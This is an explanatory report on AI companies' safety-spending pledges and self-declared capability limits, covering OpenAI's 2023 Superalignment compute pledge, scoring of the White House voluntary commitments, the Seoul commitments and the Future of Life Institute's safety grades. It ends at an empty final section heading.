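# Safety-spending pledges by AI developers and the checking of self-reported capability limits

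## What companies claim when they pledge safety spending or declare capability limits

Companies that build advanced AI make two kinds of public claim about safety. One is a spending pledge, a promise to put some amount of money, staff time or computing power into making their models less dangerous. The other is a capability limit claim, a declaration that a particular model falls below some level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company chooses the amount it pledges, defines the dangerous level, and often runs the tests itself.

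OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to safety work in 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies on dangerous capabilities. Who checks such commitments became a more pressing question on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A company that offers to slow down, or to move effort from one kind of work to another, has to say by how much, and outsiders have to be able to check.

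### Claims about inputs and claims about models

Most of the spending pledges that matter concern compute, or computing power, usually counted in hours of specialised chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's compute into three uses: serving customers, capabilities research (training stronger models and testing better methods), and safety research (making models less likely to do harm). All three use the same chips, so every hour moved to safety research comes from customers or capabilities research. The two kinds of research overlap, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can make it both safer and more useful.

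Capability limit claims are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies and lists the usual subjects of their thresholds: biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and keep running without human help, and models that automate AI research. METR is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests models or examines safety practices. Developers normally release a model with a system card, a report on the tests they ran and the safeguards they added, and the limit claim usually appears there.

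A spending pledge is a claim about inputs, such as compute, that leave records. Chips draw power, sit in known buildings and run jobs that software can log. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Verifying the spending does not show whether the research worked.

A developer that declares a capability limit is claiming that no user with any reasonable amount of skill and persistence will get the model to do a particular dangerous thing. That claim needs an upper bound on what the model can do. One success refutes it, but even a thousand failures don't establish it, because the testers may have asked badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concluded in a December 2024 report that tests can help set a lower bound on what a model can do, and that nobody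 should rely on them alone to ensure safety.

### Six things a pledge must fix

An invented company, Tamarind, announces that it "will devote 10 percent of its compute to safety". It uses 100 million chip-hours a month and divides them as in Gan's reference case, with 50 million for capabilities research, 5 million for safety research and 45 million for customers. The pledge gives an exact percentage, but an auditor could not check it until Tamarind specified six things: the amount, the base, the period, the trigger, the checker and the consequence.

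Tamarind's 10 percent pledge needs a rule for what counts towards it. If any project with some safety benefit counts, Tamarind can relabel 5 million hours of existing product work and keep its pledge without changing anything. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, ask for a definition that still works when companies reframe their work to fit it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research pass as something else. They concede that no definition will track the true effects of each project.

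The pledge also depends on its base, the total of which Tamarind promises a share. Ten percent of all its compute is 10 million hours a month, twice what it uses for safety today. Ten percent of its research compute is 5.5 million, which would add only half a million hours. The same headline could describe either pledge. Companies also narrow a base by excluding things from it, and can do so openly. For example, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) include a promise to mark AI-generated audio and video, but exclude anything "readily distinguishable from reality", such as the default voices of AI assistants.

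The length of a pledge matters more in this industry than in most because developers' compute grows so fast. In Gan's scenario, it doubles every six months. If Tamarind pledged a tenth of its current compute, it would owe a fixed 10 million hours a month. After two years of such growth, it would be using 1,600 million hours a month, and the pledge would cover about 0.6 percent of that. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured at the time of its pledge, over four years. A long period also lets a company delay the work. Delay matters in Gan's model because safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so knowledge gained late has less danger left to reduce.

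A pledge's trigger is the date or condition that starts the duty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes slowing down unconditionally, for example under a fixed cap on research compute, from slowing down only if some condition holds. Spending pledges can be divided the same way. Tamarind might promise its 10 percent from 1 January, once a model crosses a capability threshold, or once its rivals promise the same. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments, recommends making the pledge conditional on rivals when a measure is costly and ineffective if one company takes it alone. It adds that the company should explain how it could get assurance about the others. Without such an explanation, the condition may never be met, or Tamarind may be the only judge of whether it has been. The Future of Life Institute's *AI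 Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that four leading developers had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing conditions about competitors.

If Tamarind's own finance team checks the pledge, the public has only the company's word. According to Lifland, an outside auditor would have to confirm both that the compute it can see is used as the company says and that the company has no other compute. The second check is easy to forget, but Tamarind could keep accurate logs for its own data centres while training a model on chips rented elsewhere.

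Finally, a pledge needs a consequence for falling short. If Tamarind reaches 6 percent and nothing follows, its pledge was only a forecast of its spending. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish their compute figures through a channel that punishes misreporting, at first the safety framework covered by California's SB 53 and later financial disclosures, which carry liability. That addresses false reports, but the pledge also has to provide for a company that truthfully reports a shortfall, perhaps by making Tamarind make up the missing hours the next quarter. Promises about testing can lack consequences too. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out in 2023 that the White House commitments obliged companies to test their models for dangers but didn't specify how the results would affect the decision to release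 them.

An auditor could work with a version of the pledge like this, though it would make a much less attractive press release: "In every calendar month from January 2027, Tamarind will devote at least 10 percent of all chip-hours it owns or rents to research on an agreed list of safety topics. An outside auditor will publish the figure within 30 days, and Tamarind will make up any shortfall twice over in the following quarter."

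### Why the amounts differ

A model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) suggests that one flat percentage for safety pledges would fit companies of different sizes badly. It describes businesses that run a language model and pay for its mistakes. Each has a cost per unit sold of a + b/n^β, where n is the effective number of examples used in safety training, b is the size of the penalty from accidents that more training could prevent, and β sets how quickly the training helps. Each further example helps less than the one before. The saving applies to every unit sold, while the examples cost the same however much the business sells. With β equal to 1 and other things roughly equal, a business four times as large should therefore buy about twice as many examples, which is more safety work in total but half as much relative to its size. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors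 such as bad advice or abusive language, and it may not carry over to catastrophes.

In the same model, investment in safety depends on the type of product. In one case, a supplier provides a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that build chatbots on it. When a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice, the agency takes the blame. The supplier gains from safer behaviour only through the higher fee it can negotiate. That fee doesn't capture the whole benefit, so the supplier may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The competing agencies, however, tend to invest more than would maximise their joint profit. A developer that sells its own chatbot to the public is more like the agencies, so it has more reason of its own to spend on safety.

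A company's position in the race is another consideration. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that each choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In the equilibrium with restraint, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The follower never slows down, because the danger depends only on the leader and pausing would reduce the follower's profit without making anyone safer. The model takes the rate of safety progress as given, so it doesn't directly address how much to spend on safety research. Still, it gives a reasonable argument for asking more restraint of whichever company is ahead.

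The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that laboratory evidence points the same way. The paper also works out a simple version of its game, in which two players commit to being always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe play carries less than about a 52 percent chance of losing everything, the only stable outcome is that both play unsafe. Above 92 percent, both play safe. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each player expects of the other. Real companies presumably put their own risk of ruin well below half.

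Safety work also costs some companies more than others, even when they buy the same number of chip-hours. Gan compares taking those hours from customers, which reduces sales now, with taking them from capabilities research, which delays both better models and the day when that research ends and its chips become free to serve customers. The second delay is expensive only if customers could use those chips. In Gan's baseline, taking the hours from customers is cheaper if customers would end up with more than 63.5 percent of the compute, and taking them from capabilities research is cheaper below that threshold. A company whose data centres suit little besides training would fall below it. These figures come from a calibrated scenario with a single regulated developer, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact threshold.

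Competition law gives companies another reason to choose their own numbers. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat rivals' coordinated commitments to slow down as an agreement to restrict output. Rivals that agreed on each other's shares of research and safety spending might face the same problem.

Tamarind could honestly cite any of these reasons for pledging 5 percent where a rival pledges 15. It could also cite them if none were true, since outsiders can't see how large its lead is or what an hour of safety research costs it. It has good reason to pledge little, because a disaster would hit everyone, so everyone benefits from its safety work while Tamarind alone pays for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier models in which the value of arriving first weakens safety incentives, and in which a more fragmented industry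 shifts its resources towards speed. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. Avoiding embarrassment is another reason to pledge little. A company that spends 10 percent after pledging 15 has broken its word, even though it did more than a company that exceeds a 5 percent pledge by spending 8.

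### How the two claims connect

In response to low pledges, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes tying safety spending to what a company's models can do instead of letting the company set the amount. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability. ptd puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at 169. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests a similar but looser "if-then" rule, under which incentives should shift resources from risky activities to either safety work or wider use of existing models once automated AI research passes a set danger threshold.

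Such rules make the spending pledge depend on the capability claim. Suppose Tamarind promises 10 percent now and 25 percent once a model reaches 205. A thorough test of its new model would give 207 and a hasty one 203. With the lower score, Tamarind would keep 15 million chip-hours a month to serve customers or train the next model. Any duty that rises with capability depends on the capability claim in the same way, including the duty to add safeguards at a capability threshold.

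Test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, through better prompts, more attempts, extra training or access to tools. A developer such as Tamarind could stop this work early, get a lower score and report it truthfully. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has noted that researchers do not yet understand how much better elicitation will change a model's performance.

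Companies also have a reason to report high capabilities, since high scores on public benchmarks help sell their models. That should keep a general index like the ECI fairly accurate for products on the market. The incentive is much weaker for abilities that few customers pay for, such as knowledge of how to grow a pathogen, and absent for models the company hasn't released. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

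In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) looked mainly at the first version of Anthropic's policy and argued that such frameworks need some way to hold developers accountable for false negatives, where a dangerous model is rated safe. Low safety spending makes false negatives more likely. Elicitation takes compute and skilled staff, which at most companies would come out of the safety budget, so a developer with a small pledge can afford only a weak test. A weak test can underrate the model, which keeps the pledge small.

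## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI made its pledge on 5 July 2023, in a post introducing a new research team, Superalignment. The team was to find ways to keep superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, under human control. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who already ran the company's work on alignment, or getting models to do what people intend. They gave themselves four years to solve the problem.

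OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the promise twice. The first version, in the sentence that announces the team, dedicates the compute "to this effort". The second, further down, dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" there and added that "we expect many teams to contribute". Someone who read only the first version would conclude that the compute was for the team, but the second leaves room for other teams to use it.

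Leike explained in two interviews that summer what the 20 percent was a share of. He told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI could use at that moment plus everything it had ordered. When Filan asked whether the team would keep the same proportion as new compute came in, Leike said it depended on how things went, because the team might need much less, or might need more and have to ask for it. He thought that 20 percent was large enough to show OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether the company could still train leading models.

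Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the 80,000 Hours podcast, relayed a listener's worry that a fifth of the compute secured so far might look small compared with later totals. Leike replied that people should compare the pledge with earlier spending on alignment, which it increased by much more than a factor of three, rather than with spending on capabilities research. He also said that the compute was for the alignment problem and "not necessarily for this particular team", since another group could take a method his team invented and run it at scale.

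The pledge was narrower than its headline from the start, because it covered only 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date". Even Wiblin's introduction to the interview left out those words and described the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources.

### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months, ending in May 2024. Days later, Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told him that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

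According to Kahn, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the Superalignment team's budgets were far below the promised share. Between budget rounds, researchers could ask for "flex" compute to start new projects. Kahn's sources said that leaders routinely refused the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

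In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after this, because the team had lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. On either account, nobody had set the 20 percent aside. The team had to compete for chips in the same budget rounds as everyone else, and the public pledge evidently did little to help it.

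OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. In posts quoted by Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other groups.

A 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, gave a lower and more exact figure. According to Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Tech Brew's summary doesn't say what total this is a percentage of.

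The evidence that the team was short of compute is fairly strong. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or company shares they had already earned, but Leike's public complaint matches what they said. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, though it could have answered the charge by disclosing how much compute the team received.

### What OpenAI told the senators

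Five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 and cited Kahn's article. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If it did, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would uphold its promise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarised that promise as 20 percent of its computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon used the same base as the original pledge, the resources that OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023. He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. In his passage on compute, he did not say how much OpenAI had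 used so far. Altman posted a shorter version the next day, which Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* reproduced: "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

Altman's version is a larger promise than the original because it omits "secured to date", so the base could be all of OpenAI's compute, including everything it bought after 2023. It is also looser, because "safety efforts" covers far more than the alignment of superintelligence. OpenAI made this distinction itself in 2023, when it described the new team's work as "in addition to" its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on misuse, disinformation and bias.

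The effect of the looser wording depends on whether it covers the kind of work Leike described to Filan. Part of the work of OpenAI's former alignment team was training current models to follow instructions and behave well. By July 2023 that work had moved to other teams and probably occupied more than a hundred people, because the success of ChatGPT required it. If OpenAI counts such work, it could meet much of its pledge with computing it would have done anyway to improve its product. Neither Kwon nor Altman said whether this work counted.

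### Twenty units in a growing fleet

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent in each. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

An example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, where a unit is a block of chips running for a year, and that its fleet triples every year. The pledge might require a fifth of the original compute, or 20 units, in each of the four years, or 20 units in total, spread over the four years. The last row shows what many people took the pledge to mean, a fifth of the compute OpenAI has each year.

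| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 units in total, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
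| 20 percent of each year's fleet | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

The most demanding reading of the pledge requires forty times as much compute from OpenAI as the least demanding one. After two years, a fixed 20 units is only about 2 percent of the company's compute. By the fourth year, OpenAI could allocate 17 units at once, nearly all that the least demanding reading requires, and still be using less than 1 percent of its compute.

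The power drawn by OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, according to the company's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or 2.1 percent of the 2025 figure. Power understates the growth in compute, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year once better hardware is included. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute that starts at 20 percent of the total falls to 1.25 percent after two years.

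The pledge would be a larger share of the later fleet if some of the secured compute was still on order. If only 40 of the 100 units were running in July 2023, a fleet that tripled each year from 40 would reach 360 after two years, and 20 units would still be 5.6 percent of it. At first, though, those 20 units would have been half of the chips OpenAI had running. OpenAI could hardly have handed over that much at once, so it may have planned some delay. It did not announce how much compute it had secured or when the orders would arrive, so outsiders can't tell which case is right.

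The New Yorker's figure has the same problem, because Tech Brew's summary leaves out the base for the percentage. One or two percent of the 100 units secured in 2023 is 1 or 2 units, well below the 5 units a year of an even spread. But if the fleet grew smoothly from 100 units to 300, it would have reached about 250 by May 2024, and 2 percent of that is 5 units. Depending on the base, the top of the reported range is either a clear shortfall or roughly on schedule.

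### Whether OpenAI broke the pledge

OpenAI's pledge was clearest about its trigger, one of the six things a pledge must specify. The commitment took effect at once and didn't depend on what rivals did. OpenAI also gave a percentage, a base tied to a date, and a period with an end. It didn't say who would check the spending or what would happen if it fell short. Leike told Filan that OpenAI would have to tell the public if the team missed its research goal, but the company made no such commitment about missing the compute pledge.

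With no one to check OpenAI's compute use, the public had to rely on anonymous sources and a reply without numbers. An audited disclosure would have supplied the numbers but not settled the argument, because OpenAI had published neither a rule for what counted toward the pledge nor a schedule. Suppose an auditor had examined OpenAI's logs in May 2024 and found that Superalignment had used 2 units of compute and all other safety work 6. OpenAI would have been behind if the compute was meant for the team alone and due in equal yearly parts, but ahead if all safety work counted on the same schedule. If most of the compute could come in the fourth year, it would have been too early to say.

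OpenAI's position is better than the headlines suggested. The original announcement supports its claim that the pledge was never for one team alone, and Leike said much the same in public nine months before he resigned. A slow start would also have been reasonable. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing alignment methods was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the team still had a lot to learn about how to use the compute wisely. Giving a team of 25 people 20 units of compute in its first year might have wasted most of it.

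The company also had an argument for closing the team. It was spreading the work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), and alignment researchers who work alongside the people building the next model may influence it more than a separate group would. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that possibility seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by arguing for close testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. They also said they were willing to delay releasing a model that had not yet met their safety bar.

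These arguments don't explain why OpenAI's leaders refused the team's requests for more compute. The team was best placed to judge whether alignment research could use more compute, and it would not have kept asking for chips it had no use for. If the leaders were saving the compute for later or giving it to other alignment work, they could have told the team, but Kahn's source said the team never learned which schedule applied.

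The Superalignment team almost certainly didn't get a fifth of OpenAI's compute, but OpenAI had pledged that share to the problem of aligning superintelligence, with the team as its main bet. The popular account, that OpenAI promised the compute to the team and broke its word, is therefore only partly right. OpenAI left the team short of compute and then described the pledge as one about safety in general, which is hard to reconcile with what it had led people to expect in 2023. Whether it also broke the literal terms depends on how much compute other teams used for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI didn't include that in its answer to the senators.

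The pledge's literal terms have not expired either. Four years from the announcement is July 2027, so as of December 2026 OpenAI has about seven months left to use any of the 20 units it has not yet used. Its fleet is more than ten times as large as in 2023, so it could do this with a fairly small share of its compute.

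## The 2023 White House commitments, scored company by company

In July 2023, the same month as its compute pledge, OpenAI joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft in making eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to red-team their own models, which means attacking them in search of dangerous behaviour, and to have outside experts do the same. They agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another. They would guard their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, and to publish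 reports on what their models can and can't do. Finally, they promised to prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Several of these promises cost money, but none sets an amount. In the White House text, companies agree to "invest in cybersecurity" and commit "generally" to "advancing AI safety research", which a company with a single safety researcher could claim to be doing.

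The text also limits which models the commitments cover. In the July version, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then in the industry, so a company just behind the leader could release model after model without having to test any of them. The September version instead compares each new model with the company's own best one. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. California's SB 53 now covers some of those issues, but the text names no one to decide when the promises have lapsed.

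### 480 judgements

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, making 480 judgements in total. They split the eight commitments into these indicators, taking each one word for word from the White House text. A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count.

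Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole group then settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6 percent. About half of the final scores are 1s, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scoring evidently depended a good deal on judgement, and Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

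The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent and Apple last with 13.3, although Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

| Company | Signed | Points (of 30) | Share | Points for protecting weights (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% | 2 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% | 2 |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% | 1 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% | 2 |
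| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 67% | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 67% | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% | 0 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50% | 0 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50% | 0 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 47% | 3 (by default) |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% | 0 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40% | 0 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0 |
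| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% | 0 |

These totals follow the paper's indicator-by-indicator scores. Its running text gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7 percent each, which doesn't fit the reported average.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, against 44.6 percent for those that signed in September. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other companies. Membership earned a company two points for sharing information, but that explains less than 7 percentage points of the almost 34-point gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, their high scores may be weak evidence that signing changed what they did.

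### What a zero can mean

In the study, companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The three indicators were security controls around the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. Only Anthropic showed that it had an insider-threat programme.

The paper also gives a second average for the same commitment, 22.9 percent. The two averages differ by three points out of a possible 48, which is Palantir's score in the detailed tables. The researchers gave Palantir full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. The 17 percent figure counts Palantir among the companies that scored zero.

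Default points had a larger effect on the commitment about AI-generated audio and images, where companies averaged 92.2 percent. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce either, and each got all four points automatically. Excluding those 32 judgements lowers the average across all commitments from 53 percent to 50 percent.

A company could score zero on weight security because it guarded its weights badly, or because it guarded them well but didn't say how. Companies have a legitimate reason not to disclose this, since a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without making their models easier to steal. The scores could also depend on fine points of wording. Anthropic missed its third point because its safety policy discussed tools for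 managing access without specifically saying that they restricted access to weights.

Other zeros are better evidence that a company did nothing. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A company that offered such a reward would have had good reason to publicise it, because a reward nobody has heard of can't attract reports.

Some companies scored zero for work they had done and reported. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no points for red-teaming, because it hadn't shown that the exercises covered misuse, harms to society and national security. Meta said it had kept the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Nobody had the authority to settle such disagreements, because the White House had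 set up no way to monitor the commitments.

A point is also limited evidence, because the researchers relied on the companies' own documents and gave credit even when a company's other conduct counted against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

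This method could reveal little about safety resources. The point for advancing safety research required some safety research or research tools but no particular amount, and 12 of the 16 companies earned it. OpenAI, for example, got the point, and the researchers cited its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. They excluded journalism, so Kahn's report on the Superalignment team could not affect the score.

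The indicator most closely related to resources is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection did so. The paper's explanation cites their teams' role before launches and their power to block malicious users, but doesn't mention budgets. OpenAI scored zero because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team.

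Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments fitted to each company's business, since a company that trains no models has no weights of its own to guard. Because a score of zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it disclosed nothing, they recommend that companies voluntarily disclose information outsiders can verify. For example, each company could publish a report six months after signing on what it did about each commitment and whether it changed its behaviour. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments. Such reports would help resolve the ambiguity, but without an outside check they would still be the companies' own accounts.

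### "Sufficient resources" in the Seoul commitments

The commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul in May 2024 were easier for outsiders to check. Nine of the White House signatories made them, along with seven other organisations, including xAI, Samsung and France's Mistral AI. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

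The text is much vaguer about what the companies would spend on this. They promised to "continually invest" in their ability to assess and reduce risks, and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to keeping the other promises. The clause doesn't specify an amount, a base for calculating one, or a test of whether the resources are sufficient. Each company also writes its own thresholds and procedures, so it decides how much work there is to pay for. A company that plans two short tests of each model needs far less than one that plans months of elicitation, but both could truthfully call their resources sufficient.

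In another clause, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about all of this, including the resources, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Compute budgets are an obvious candidate for that exception. Companies should still share the details they can't publish with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate". OpenAI agreed to this clause two months before it sent the senators a reply without compute figures.

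### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, whether or not they promised them. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute used press reports. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey.

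Five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Not replying could lower a company's grade because it left gaps in the evidence and because replying is itself one of the indicators.

The panel gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's C is compatible with the 83 percent it got from Wang and colleagues, because they looked for documents showing that it had done what it promised, while the panel judged whether its practices were good enough.

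The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has strong views of its own and calls planning for existential risk, such as human extinction, a "pressing need". One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, so a developer that considers such a ban mistaken can lose credit for its opinion. The institute also chose the panel. Still, its concern with existential risk seems to have had little effect on the ranking. Based on the published letter grades, dropping the existential safety domain, where no company got more than a D+, would raise Anthropic to about a B- and leave the top four in the same order.

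The panel was especially critical of companies that had weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy. OpenAI's revised policy allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Meta had also retreated. All four companies had signed the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds (Google signed for DeepMind), and that promise has no exception for what competitors do. But the Seoul text also allows signatories' approaches to "evolve" if they publicly explain why, so a company can rewrite its policy, publish its reasons and claim that it is still keeping the commitment.

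The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and must assume that their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, so it chose indicators for which companies had published enough to compare. It says it can't assess, for example, how much companies spend on securing model weights, so the index has no separate indicator for model-weight security, on which 11 companies scored zero in the earlier study.

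None of the 37 indicators measures how much money, compute or staff a company devotes to safety. The closest ones track published safety research and support for outside researchers, which can include funding. Panellists did raise the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly for having dedicated safety teams, and the index criticises xAI for showing no evidence of a meaningful one. But a company that quietly halved its safety researchers' compute would probably keep its grade until the cut affected what they published.

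## What Anthropic and OpenAI said they spent on safety in 2026

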